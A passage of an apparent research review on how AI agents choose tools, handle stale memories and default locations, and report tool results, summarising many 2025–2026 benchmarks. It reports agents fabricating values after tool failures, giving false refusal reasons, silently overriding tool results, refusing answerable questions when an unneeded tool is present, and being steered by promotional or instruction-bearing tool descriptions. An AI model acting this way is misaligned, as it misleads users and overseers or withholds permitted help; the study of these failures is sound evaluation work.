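The study tested small models on facts about invented people. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests and graded the answers, and human reviewers agreed with 93.5% of the grades they checked. The results don't show how well a leading model of late 2026 would do with the same facts.

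### Trusting an outdated fact

An agent can find the newer fact and still act on the old one. Chao and colleagues, whose test includes the user who moves from Seattle to Portland, asked about each change in three ways. For a user who used to cycle to work but has since broken a leg, the questions might be:

1. Does the user still commute by bike?
2. Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?
3. Since the user cycles every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan?

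Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the study, passed 69% of direct questions like the first, 55% of requests like the second and 14% of those like the third, which wrongly assume that the old fact still holds. In these cases, the model had to infer the change from a different fact, such as the injury. When the new information concerned the same fact, such as a new home, the scores were 92%, 71% and 30%. Asking an agent for the user's address would therefore be a poor test of whether it will use the new address in a task.

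Memory software can add to the problem. In one system that Chao and colleagues examined, a search for the direct questions retrieved the newer evidence in 77.5% of cases but ranked the old evidence first in 88.2%. Even when the newer evidence was among the results, the system failed 56.1% of these questions. *StaleBench* (2026) attributes such errors to the fact that two versions of a fact match a question about equally well, which gives a similarity search little basis for ranking the newer one higher. On real facts that had changed, the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time.

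Agents make similar mistakes with time. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a user who books a health check for 6 May, returns to the conversation on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The agents could call a clock, and reliably did so when the prompt gave no date. Some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, yet many still told the user to prepare for it.

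When the agents were told explicitly that the appointment date had passed, none of the 190 test responses treated the appointment as upcoming. But answers that avoided this error often assumed that the user had attended, although no record showed this. The test used Chinese-language conversations and five models, so the rates may differ for other languages and models. Still, the result suggests that for "weather now", a tool could return "reading taken six hours ago" along with the timestamp, so that the model doesn't have to calculate the reading's age and then apply it.

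Other agents often don't seem to consider time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examined how agents decide whether to call a tool after time has passed in a conversation. Words such as "time", "date" and "hour" appeared in under 15% of the reasoning traces from the Qwen3 models it analysed. An agent like this might repeat the morning's temperature in the afternoon because that reading is already in the conversation.

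### Using a true fact in the wrong place

Updating the agent's memory would help if the Leeds user had moved to Lisbon, but a traveller's saved address is still correct. The agent has to recognise that "weather now" is usually about where the user is, whereas "will my pipes freeze tonight?" is probably about home.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) offers a way to grade this judgement by sorting memories into those an assistant should ignore, those that may help and those that should determine the answer. A taste for Sichuan food is irrelevant to checking the weather but may help with ordering dinner, while being vegetarian should always affect the order. The same memory can therefore fall into different categories for different requests. The Leeds address should determine the answer about the pipes, but it shouldn't override a current location in Lisbon.

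*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes several ways in which a valid memory can mislead an agent. The agent may treat a past preference as the goal of a new task, or apply one user's preference to a group. An agent would make the second mistake if a colleague asked about the weather in a shared chat and it gave the forecast for the account owner's home town. An outdated memory can also influence an answer after the agent has recognised the newer one, so that the reply is mostly but not entirely correct.

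Memory tests can differ in whether they reward an agent for using stored personal information or for leaving it out. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), at least one argument of each tool call must come from the user's stored facts. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions that don't call for any personal information and checks that the agent doesn't use it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also checks for personal details that are stale, repetitive or sensitive. An agent that always uses memory could do well on the first test and badly on the other two, so a fair assessment needs both kinds of task.

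### What models assume when nobody says

If an agent has no usable signal, or doesn't look for one, it may fall back on a default from its training. Researchers have long studied questions whose answers depend on where or when someone asks them, including in the 2021 SituatedQA dataset. Later work by Malaviya and colleagues on "contextualized evaluation" emphasised how much answers to vague questions depend on the context a model fills in. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) builds on that work.

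Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, measured these defaults with 44 questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?", translated into 12 languages. They tested 32 models and gave them no clue to the country except the language. Because some countries share an answer with the United States, the researchers calculated the bias as:

US bias = share of responses containing the US answer − share expected from the correct local answers

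Across the 11 languages other than English, the average difference was 24 percentage points (50% versus 26%). The differences for individual models ranged from about zero to 42 points.

The 24% includes 17.5% of responses that gave a correct local answer along with an unnecessary US one, and 6.5% that gave the US answer instead of the local one. Training models to follow instructions increased the US bias, apparently because the trained models listed more possible answers and often included the United States. Within a language, models also favoured countries with more speakers, so a Spanish speaker in Honduras was less likely to get a local answer than one in Mexico.

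Wang and Suresh asked seven models about 60 legal and administrative topics in English and Chinese, without naming a country. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the English responses were based on US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese responses on China's. Without that requirement, English responses were often general or covered several countries. An operator who asks for short, direct answers may therefore cause a model to guess the wrong country when it would otherwise have answered more broadly. The prompts were short noun phrases, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", and real users probably give more clues about which country they mean.

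Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the location or state which place its answer covers. The scoring rules in *WildSEEK* (2026) are similar. They penalise an answer that assumes US rules without a cue in the question, unless it says prominently that it is specific to the United States.

There is less evidence about units. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) includes a trace in which a user asks for the current weather in Quintana Roo. The model identifies this as a state in Mexico, notes that the user gave no unit and concludes that "the default is Fahrenheit", although Mexico uses Celsius. It then leaves the unit out of its call, so the tool uses its own default. The model's assumption may have come from the tool's description, and one trace is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

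Models also have a default year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) measured it by asking models for the year directly and by checking which years they associated with the past or future tense. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6% of cases but the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%. A model that can repeat today's date may therefore still treat years as past or future as if its training had just ended. The study didn't test whether this affects an agent's tool calls.

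### Resolving "there" and guessing at hidden needs

An agent can combine several signals from a phone. Srivastava, Basu and colleagues (*Listening Alone, Understanding Together*, 2026) built CONCORD, an assistant that listens to conversations but records only its owner, to protect privacy. It uses location, Wi-Fi network, calendar and earlier remarks to work out what the owner means by phrases such as "there" or "after that".

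On artificial conversations, CONCORD detected 78.3% of the references that needed context, compared with 28.4% for a model with no special method. Its interpretations had an average similarity of 58.1% to the correct answers, which measures how alike the descriptions are, not how often CONCORD was right. "Clinic hallway" and "north wing corridor" could be the same place despite the different wording, while Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine, are different places whose names look almost identical in text.

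When the phone's signals aren't enough, CONCORD queries the other person's assistant for the missing detail instead of guessing. It detected 91.4% of missing details and raised a false alarm in 6.8% of cases. For "weather now", the user is already in the conversation, so the agent can ask them.

*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied needs that go beyond the literal question. In its simulated town, someone who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. AURA first estimates the gap between the question and the likely need on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger the gap, the more lookups it may make before answering.

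On 100 questions with a hidden need, AURA scored 0.804 out of 1 for addressing that need. A standard agent that chose lookups as it went scored 0.733, and a model with no tools scored 0.223. But the estimated gap didn't predict how much the extra lookups would help. A simpler version that used the gap only to limit the number of extra lookups scored 0.827. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, answered the questions and graded the answers.

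People who compared AURA's answers with the standard agent's showed no significant preference on three measures and rated AURA lower on factual accuracy. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long, and Li and colleagues concluded that more of what it said was unsupported by its lookups. If an agent takes "weather now" to mean "do I need an umbrella?", adding the chance of rain could help, but only if the tool returned that figure.

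### The privacy cost of looking

Even a harmless weather lookup can reveal the user's location to the agent's operator and the weather service. Li and colleagues measured a similar trade-off between accuracy and privacy. On 50 factual questions about the town, an agent that called all eight tools every time scored 0.766 for accuracy and 5.00 for exposing sensitive information. AURA made 1.4 calls on average and scored 0.696 for accuracy and 0.92 for exposure. On 30 privacy-sensitive questions, AURA never called a forbidden tool, while the standard agent did so in 25.6% of cases. Their accuracy on these questions did not differ significantly.

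Permission settings also need care. *ToolSandbox* (2024) simulates a phone whose location tool works only if location services are on. In a similar case, when a tool fails because mobile service is off, agents are expected to turn it on. That may be reasonable for sending a message, but a user may have turned location off deliberately, and an agent that turns it back on to answer "weather now" overrides that choice.

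The earlier expected-loss example can also account for privacy. Looking up the user's location had a total expected loss of 0.14, compared with 0.3 for answering for the most likely place and naming it. If revealing the user's location adds a loss greater than the difference, 0.16, the agent should skip the lookup, answer for the saved home and name it in the answer.

Asking makes more sense when the agent has no good guess. If it has only a 40% chance of naming the right place, guessing has an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 1 for asking. The user can type "Lisbon", which is precise enough for a weather report and doesn't reveal their street or hotel. But if the user has already agreed to share their location for weather requests, asking again adds a delay without giving them more privacy.

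## Experiments on which tool the agent chooses

An agent that knows the user is in Lisbon still has to choose a tool, with only the tools' names, descriptions and arguments to go by. Suppose an assistant has these three tools:

| Tool | Description | Why it could seem to fit "weather now" |
|---|---|---|
| `get_weather` | Current conditions at one place | The request mentions weather |
| `web_search` | Finds up-to-date information on any subject | "Now" calls for something recent |
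| `get_calendar` | Lists today's events and where they are | "Now" is a time, and an event could reveal where the user is |

The weather tool is the best source for a current reading. A web search might do nearly as well, or might return yesterday's page. The calendar has no weather data, but it may show where the user is, so reading it first may be sensible if the agent doesn't know the location. A test that marks every calendar call as a mistake would penalise some good runs.

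### Finding the first step that failed

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested how well agents cope when something interferes with a tool call. They built 40 small programs with fixed outputs, including `get_weather`, `get_temperature` and `get_air_quality`, and used 16 of them. Each of the 48 basic tasks had a known correct tool, arguments and result. The researchers then introduced errors at one of four points:

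- **The tool list.** They replaced clear names with internal-looking codes, made descriptions vaguer or made neighbouring tools look more alike.
- **The request.** They made it indirect, left details implicit, or added a distraction or a contradiction.
- **The run.** The tool timed out, became unavailable or gave unclear error messages.
- **The result.** The tool returned data with missing, outdated or competing values.

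There were 14 kinds of alteration, each in a light, medium and heavy version. With the unaltered tasks, this gave 2,208 records per model and 15,456 across all seven. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

| Model | Unaltered | Altered tool list | Altered request | Runtime fault | Damaged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
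| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0 | 92.6 | 80.9 | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 70.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen Plus | 100.0 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 90.0 | 74.8 | 63.7 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.7 | 95.8 | 78.3 | 61.6 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 64.8 | 42.0 |
| Average | 97.9 | 91.8 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 45.5 |

Near-perfect scores on clean tasks are therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle an awkward request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 97.4% of tasks when the request was lightly altered, but only 51.0% when it was heavily altered. Two problems at once usually lowered success more than either alone. In five medium-strength combinations, average success was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% when only the harder alteration in each pair was applied.

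The error that appears in a trace may have started earlier. If an agent calls the wrong tool and fills in arguments for that tool, the arguments will look wrong too. The scoring program therefore works through a fixed list of checks: whether the model made a call, whether the format was valid, whether the tool existed and was the right one, whether the arguments were present and correct, and whether the run succeeded. It then compares the visible error with the errors that the alteration could have caused, either directly or at a later step. If the visible error could be a later consequence, the program records the earliest step that could explain it as the source.

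By this method, 89.9% of the failures from altered requests were wrong tool choices. The tasks probably explain much of this, because many tools were similar to another tool. In one task, a user wants to get from a hotel to an exhibition by metro and asks for "the way to go, not just the time". That phrase separates the route tool from the travel-time tool, so making it vaguer makes both seem suitable. The order of the checks also affects this figure, since a run with both the wrong tool and the wrong arguments counts as a wrong tool choice.

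The figure doesn't mean that nine in ten misread requests in everyday use lead to the wrong tool. Even when Zheng and colleagues made a request vague, the agent could recover the details without asking. Their test would not cover "weather now" with no place in the context, where the agent is more likely to invent an argument than to choose the wrong tool.

To test whether the diagnoses were useful, the researchers tried two repairs on GPT-5.4 mini, each on 30 tasks. Adding clear names beside the altered tool names raised success from 21 tasks to all 30. For altered requests, they told the model to reason step by step about the arguments, and success stayed at 21. That fits the diagnosis, because better arguments can't fix a call to the wrong tool. But the clear names largely reversed the researchers' own changes, and the researchers didn't test whether advice about choosing a tool would help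 with the altered requests.

They also examined 98 failures to see whether correcting the step the program identified as the cause would have rescued the task. It would have in 71 cases, including all 48 with a single error. Correcting that one step would not have rescued any of the 22 runs with several independent errors, so some failures have no single cause.

### Decoys that reveal a reason

To find out why agents choose the wrong tool, Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, added decoys to the tool list, each designed to expose one weakness. They ran eight models on 120 tasks, three times in each of three conditions, for 8,640 runs. For tasks that included a decoy, the table gives the percentage in which the model called it. The first column of figures is the average for six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

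| Decoy and example | Commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated claims: a "research-grade" converter for 5 miles to kilometres | 21.6 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Unstated login: a private file reader that returns a login error | 9.4 | 20.9 | 18.1 |
| Too narrow: a forecast tool fixed to Mumbai | 2.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Stale data: a search tool whose description mentions cached results | 2.1 | 14.4 | 11.7 |
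| Old version: a news search from 2023 | 0.9 | 25.5 | 16.7 |
| Impossible argument: a second weather tool that needs a key the agent lacks | 0.8 | 24.5 | 29.2 |

Commercial models nearly always avoided tools that were outdated or impossible to use, but they often chose tools described as more powerful. On average, decoys received 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's tool calls on a task, 17.8% of GPT-5.2's, 31.1% of GPT-4.1's and 37.8% of the small Llama model's, which was the highest rate.

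Some of these calls were arguably reasonable. Opus used the Mumbai tool when a user wanted a forecast for Mumbai. The login decoy's description left out the login requirement, so an agent could only suspect it from the name. Runs that called a decoy succeeded 52% of the time if the agent went on to call a correct tool, and 16% of the time if it didn't.

A strong model might avoid decoys just by spotting suspicious phrases, so Anand and Chattaraj toned down the wording. The leading models' average rate of choosing decoys hardly changed, from 7.9% to 7.5%. GPT-4.1 chose the decoys with inflated claims less often, in 49.2% of tasks instead of 57.9%, presumably because the exaggerated wording was part of why it had chosen them.

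### Several tools that do the same job

Separate companies often offer tools for the same purpose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets an assistant connect to tools on independently run servers, so the assistant may have several weather tools to choose from. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined records of 367,174 MCP tools from five public directories. After removing duplicates and incomplete records, they found 639 tools for getting the weather. Tools with the same name can take different arguments. For example, 169 tools called `send_email` used 78 different sets of arguments.

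In August and September 2026, the researchers gave five models choices between tools that differed in only one respect, such as the name of an argument. They moved each tool around the list and separated the effect of position from the effect of wording with this model:

probability of choosing tool *i* ∝ exp(βx*ᵢ* + γ*ᵢ*)

Here x*ᵢ* is 1 if the tool has the more common or more complete wording and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of that wording, and γ*ᵢ* is the effect of the tool's place in the list. Having that wording multiplies the odds of the agent choosing the tool over another by exp(β).

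In the weather task, each tool had the description "Get current weather for a location" and one required argument, named either `location` or `input`. When given three tools to choose from, all five models favoured `location`. The estimated odds were about 6 to 1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 9 to 1 for Qwen3.7-Plus, and more than 80 to 1 for GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weather service could therefore lose most of its calls because a developer chose a vague argument name.

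The models seem to treat the argument's name as evidence of what the tool needs. When an email tool's recipient argument was named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool in 1 to 10% of cases. With `receiver`, they chose it in 35 to 51%. An ID sounds like an account number, which the user hadn't supplied. Adding the same explanation of the argument to both tools removed most of the difference.

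Such preferences can even lead a model to pass over the only tool that can do what the user asked. When the user wanted to copy someone in on an email and only one tool allowed it, all five models chose that tool every time, wherever it was in the list. But when the same tool also used `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53 to 67% of cases.

### The first tool in the list

When two tools are equally suitable, an agent often chooses the one listed first. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave GPT-4.1 pairs of tools with the same function, description and arguments. The model used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of tests and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second tool correctly.

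The effect has persisted in newer models. Li and colleagues gave five models an order-placing task with two tools that differed only in name, and all five picked the first tool in 92 to 100% of cases. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) found a gap of 72 percentage points between first and second place for both GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

In an exploratory experiment by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second tool, choosing the first only 21% of the time. But in Li and colleagues' order task, the same model always chose the first tool when only the names or descriptions differed. Its preference evidently depends on the set-up, so a developer can't correct for it by always putting the best tool in the same position.

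In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how seven models chose among five interchangeable services in each of ten categories, including weather. They rotated the order of the services and measured how far the choices were from an even split. Depending on the model, 17% to 50% of the choices would have had to change to split them evenly across the five positions, and 25% to 37% to split them evenly across the services. Position affected the choices more when no service was strongly favoured.

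Changing the descriptions affected these choices more than changing the names did. Training data also affected them. After the researchers gave Qwen3-8B extra training on text about one language-identification service, that service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

An uneven split can harm the user only if the tools differ in quality. For example, two weather services may update at different times, and their descriptions may omit this. A service's position in the list could then determine whether the answer to "weather now" is ten minutes or three hours old.

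### Praise in a tool's description

Anyone who offers a tool can write a flattering description of it. Faghih and colleagues added a sentence to a tool's description that called it the most effective tool for its purpose and said it "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of tests, compared with 10.5% for an otherwise identical tool. The researchers tested each pair in both orders, so position can't explain the difference.

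That sentence contains an instruction as well as praise. Wang tested praise alone, with phrases such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4 nano and 43 for GPT-5.4 mini. Adding a checkable fact about the tool raised its share no more than adding a single superlative.

Praise in a tool's description never led either model to choose a tool that didn't cover the right region or language, but it made both models more likely to choose tools whose numerical limits were too small. With praise, the rate of such choices rose from 16% to 51% for nano and from 0% to 21% for mini. For "weather now", this suggests that a model would reject a tool that covers only Japan, however flattering its description, but might choose a praised tool that updates only every six hours.

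Wang also tried to reduce the effect. Listing limits in separate fields, with no sales text, raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. In an exploratory test of five models, a "Sponsored" label made four of them much less likely to choose the promoted tool. A system prompt warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points.

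### More tools, or more similar ones

A longer tool list usually makes the choice harder. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that accuracy in choosing a tool fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. With the long list, it worked better to search for the 15 most relevant tools first and show the model only those. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.7% with 15 tools, 50.8% with 120, and 59.8% when the list of 120 was cut to 43.

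The number of tools may matter less than how similar they are. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) identified easily confused options as the main cause of declining accuracy when agents choose among packaged skills. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy. Near-duplicates, such as two calculators with slightly different assumptions, pushed the right tool out of the search results. When the right tool did appear, the model still had to distinguish it from similar ones.

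Anand and Chattaraj's results also suggest that adding more decoys doesn't always lead agents to call them more often. When they put all six kinds of decoy in every task, five of the six commercial models directed a smaller share of their calls to decoys than before. For the small Qwen3-8B, that share rose from 29.1% to 71.5%.

Shortening the list can remove a tool the agent later needs, a problem that better descriptions avoid. According to *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026), small agents lost less accuracy as the list grew when descriptions stated clearly what each tool covers. If an assistant has both `get_weather` and `get_forecast`, their descriptions could specify that the first returns only current conditions and the second only future ones.

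### Tools with missing descriptions

Some tools have almost no description. To see how agents would manage with such tools, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) removed information from the tools in *OpaqueToolsBench*. One part of the benchmark uses simple tasks, such as fetching the current weather, with two to four tools each. GPT-5 completed 95% of these tasks with full documentation. When it had a description of each tool but not the tool's real name or any information about its arguments, it completed none, because it kept calling the tools with empty arguments.

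The researchers then let a model try the tools and rewrite their descriptions based on the error messages and results, without seeing the correct answers to these tasks. This raised GPT-5's success rate from zero to 86%. The success rate still reached 80% when the original tools had neither real names nor descriptions.

Differences between tools that accept the same input were harder to discover. In a chess task, GPT-5 could consult four programs, each suited to a different stage of the game. It picked the best one 64.4% of the time with full descriptions and 23.5% without them, which is about chance. Rewriting the descriptions after practice games raised the 23.5% to 40.1%. Two weather services that accept the same town name would pose a similar problem if only one had reliable readings for small towns, because a single successful call wouldn't reveal the difference.

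### When an unneeded tool suppresses an answer

A tool can affect an answer even if the agent never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 questions that they could answer from memory, then repeated the questions with a related but unnecessary tool available. For instance, an assistant with a current-weather tool might be asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

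| Model | Correct with no tool (%) | Correct with an unneeded tool (%) | Called that tool (%) | Correct with tool and added instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
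| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

Llama called the tool in most cases, which probably caused many of its errors. Flash-Lite seldom called it but still lost three quarters of its answers. For example, it correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when the weather tool was available. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. Flash-Lite would have scored well on a test that checked only for unnecessary calls.

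The instruction in the last column told the models that tools were optional and didn't limit what they could answer. It helped all four models that had lost many answers. But it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on questions that needed the tool from 95.4% to 86.8%, while Llama's rose from 35.0% to 87.2%. An operator who adds such a line should check that "weather now" still triggers a weather call.

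### Which effects persist in newer models

The preference for a position in the list does not appear to have weakened. The gap between first and second place was about 67 points for GPT-4.1 in 2025 and 72 points for GPT-5.4 mini in 2026, though the tests differed. Argument names and sales language still influence models released in 2026. Models have improved more clearly at resisting misleading tools. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 called decoys a little over half as often as GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never called them.

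Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still make wrong choices when a request is altered, although both completed every unaltered task in Zheng and colleagues' test. It is less certain that unneeded tools still keep models from answering, because Paturi and colleagues tested older models, two of which were already almost unaffected.

None of the experiments on order, praise, decoys or unneeded tools included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. In Zhao and colleagues' study, these two models handled visible ambiguity much better than earlier models. Li and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning where they could. A model that reasons before it calls a tool might compare the options more carefully, but if two weather tools have identical descriptions, reasoning can't show which has the more recent reading.

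## Experiments on whether the answer matches what the tool returned

Even when an agent makes the right tool call, its reply can be incoherent, meaning that it doesn't fit the tool's result or the request. In each of these examples, the agent correctly called the weather tool for Lisbon, where the user is.

| What the agent had | What it replied | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 18 °C in Lisbon, and 9 °C in Leeds from an earlier call | "It's 9 degrees in Lisbon." | Another city's figure |
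| 18 °C now, and 23 °C from yesterday's conversation | "It's 23 degrees." | Yesterday's reading |
| 18 °C | "It's 18 °F." | Wrong unit |
| An error message | "It's 17 degrees and sunny." | Invented value |
| 18 °C, with wind, humidity, pressure and a ten-day forecast | Six paragraphs covering all of it | Far more than the user wanted |

The first four replies conflict with the tool's result or have no basis in it. The last is accurate but unhelpful to someone who wanted one temperature. A reader can spot that fault from the reply alone, but usually needs the trace to find the faults in the first four.

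### A benchmark that separates four failures

Many tests of tool use give a single score, so an agent that never calls a tool can look the same as one that calls it and ignores the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these failures using 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each field has 150 tasks that need a tool and 50 that the model should answer from its own knowledge, even though tools are available. If the model calls a tool, the test program returns a prepared result and allows no further calls, so the model must then answer.

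The prepared results differ from what a model would probably guess. For example, a tool might return a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggests about $180. An answer of $180 shows that the model didn't use the result. A correct answer would prove little if the tool returned a more predictable value, such as 18 degrees for Lisbon in April, because a model could have guessed that from the city's climate.

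Four labels describe the failures:

- Tool skipped: the task needed a tool, but no valid call ran. A call that the model only wrote out in its answer counts as skipped.
- Result ignored: the model called the right tool, but its answer doesn't reflect the result.
- Output invented: the answer adds details, such as figures or dates, that the tool didn't return.
- Tool used needlessly: the model called a tool for a question it should have answered directly.

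A rule-based program and two model judges label every run. The program checks whether a tool call ran, whether the expected value appears in the answer, and whether the answer contains details that the tool didn't return. It applies the same rules every time but can reject a faithful paraphrase, such as "5h 47m" for 347 minutes. The judges, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, can accept such paraphrases. One works through a decision tree, and the other first looks for evidence in the trace.

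The program and the two judges each assign a label, and the majority label is used. If all three disagree, which happened in 1.5% of cases, the program's label is used. The judges overruled the program in 8.4% of cases. The three agreed less reliably on ignored results than on skipped tools, so small differences in the number of ignored results mean little.

The table shows eight of the 19 models in the main comparison. The first four columns of figures are percentages of the 750 tasks that needed a tool, and the last is a percentage of the 250 that didn't.

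| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented output | Used a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.8 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
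| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Grok 4.3 scored highest, at 86.33%, although chance could explain its lead over the second-placed model. The score covers only tasks that needed a tool, and in most of the tasks Grok failed, it never called one. When it called the right tool, it used the result correctly about 98% of the time. The benchmark is therefore hard mainly because models skip calls, and misreported results are a smaller problem for the leading models.

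### Similar scores, opposite faults

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 70B used tool results correctly at similar rates, 65.3% and 62.6%. But Qwen never called a tool needlessly, while Llama did so on 77.7% of the tasks that didn't need one, even though the prompt told it to answer conceptual questions directly. With a weather tool, Qwen's typical mistake would be to answer "weather now" without calling the tool. Llama would also look up the weather when asked what causes wind.

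Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 mini have almost identical scores, but GPT-5.4 mini ignored results or invented output in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 0.8% for Qwen. Qwen skipped more calls, which an operator's software can easily detect. A wrong figure after a real call is harder to catch.

Users may not notice even when a model makes no tool call. Soni left two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B, out of the main ranking because they made no clean tool calls on the tasks that needed one. Some of their answers still began with "Per" and a tool's name, followed by plausible figures. For Mistral, the software that parses the model's calls may have been partly responsible for the lack of clean calls. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a related failure in which a model made a call, wrote its own tool results, then repeated that the tool had completed until its output became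 meaningless.

The rates also varied by subject. Among the 17 models other than Llama, the median rate of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, based only on the program's labels. Soni suggests that models may have stronger expectations about share prices and similar figures. Models may also have expectations about the weather in a well-known city, but none of the tasks tested this.

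### When the tool itself is wrong

In the finance prompt, Soni calls the tool's result "ground truth" and tells the model to report it even if it seems wrong. The benchmark therefore rewards trusting the tool, which is reasonable only if the tool is reliable. The task is harder when the tool is unreliable. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with damaged results, average success fell to 45.5%.

A model can be right to ignore a tool's result. In an example from *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a calculator returns 29 when the right answer is 30. The model continues with 30, without calling the calculator again or mentioning the error. The answer is right, but the user can't tell that the model overrode its tool. If a model did the same with a surprising but accurate temperature, its reply would be wrong but look just as confident.

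Soni's prompt lets the agent respond better by reporting the value first and then saying that it looks unusual. If a weather tool returned "65 degrees Celsius", the agent could give that reading and add that the unit is probably Fahrenheit.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers planted faults in the tools used by six models. The models treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where none existed, so part of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Telling the models to check after every call didn't close the gap between the two kinds of fault.

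*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes tests in which a program alters a tool's result after a successful call but leaves the source data unchanged. One kind of error attaches a plausible amount to the wrong entity. Checking that the amount is within a sensible range can't detect this error, so the agent needs evidence that the value belongs to the right entity. For example, nine degrees is a believable temperature for Lisbon in January, so a range check would accept a nine-degree reading from Leeds as Lisbon's.

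*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, treats a silent failure as a property of the whole chain from agent to data source, including the code that connects them. The weather service may therefore not be at fault. For example, it could send the time of each observation, and the operator's code could drop that time before the model sees the result.

### Invented values after a failure

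In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built 1,024 cases in which the tool returned nothing usable. The cases covered 16 fields, including weather, and each question asked for an exact value that only the tool could supply. The model had to call the tool, and every retry returned the same unusable result.

The researchers called a reply dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's result couldn't support, or refused for a false reason, such as "I can't access weather data" when the weather tool had just returned garbled text. The main experiment prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, to base its answer on the returned value. On the 688 questions that clearly fell within the tool's stated purpose, 14.1% of replies were dishonest.

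| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies (%) |
|---|---|
| A redacted value, marked as a success | 45.3 |
| Corrupted text, marked as a success | 23.3 |
| An outdated or unavailable value, marked as a success | 18.6 |
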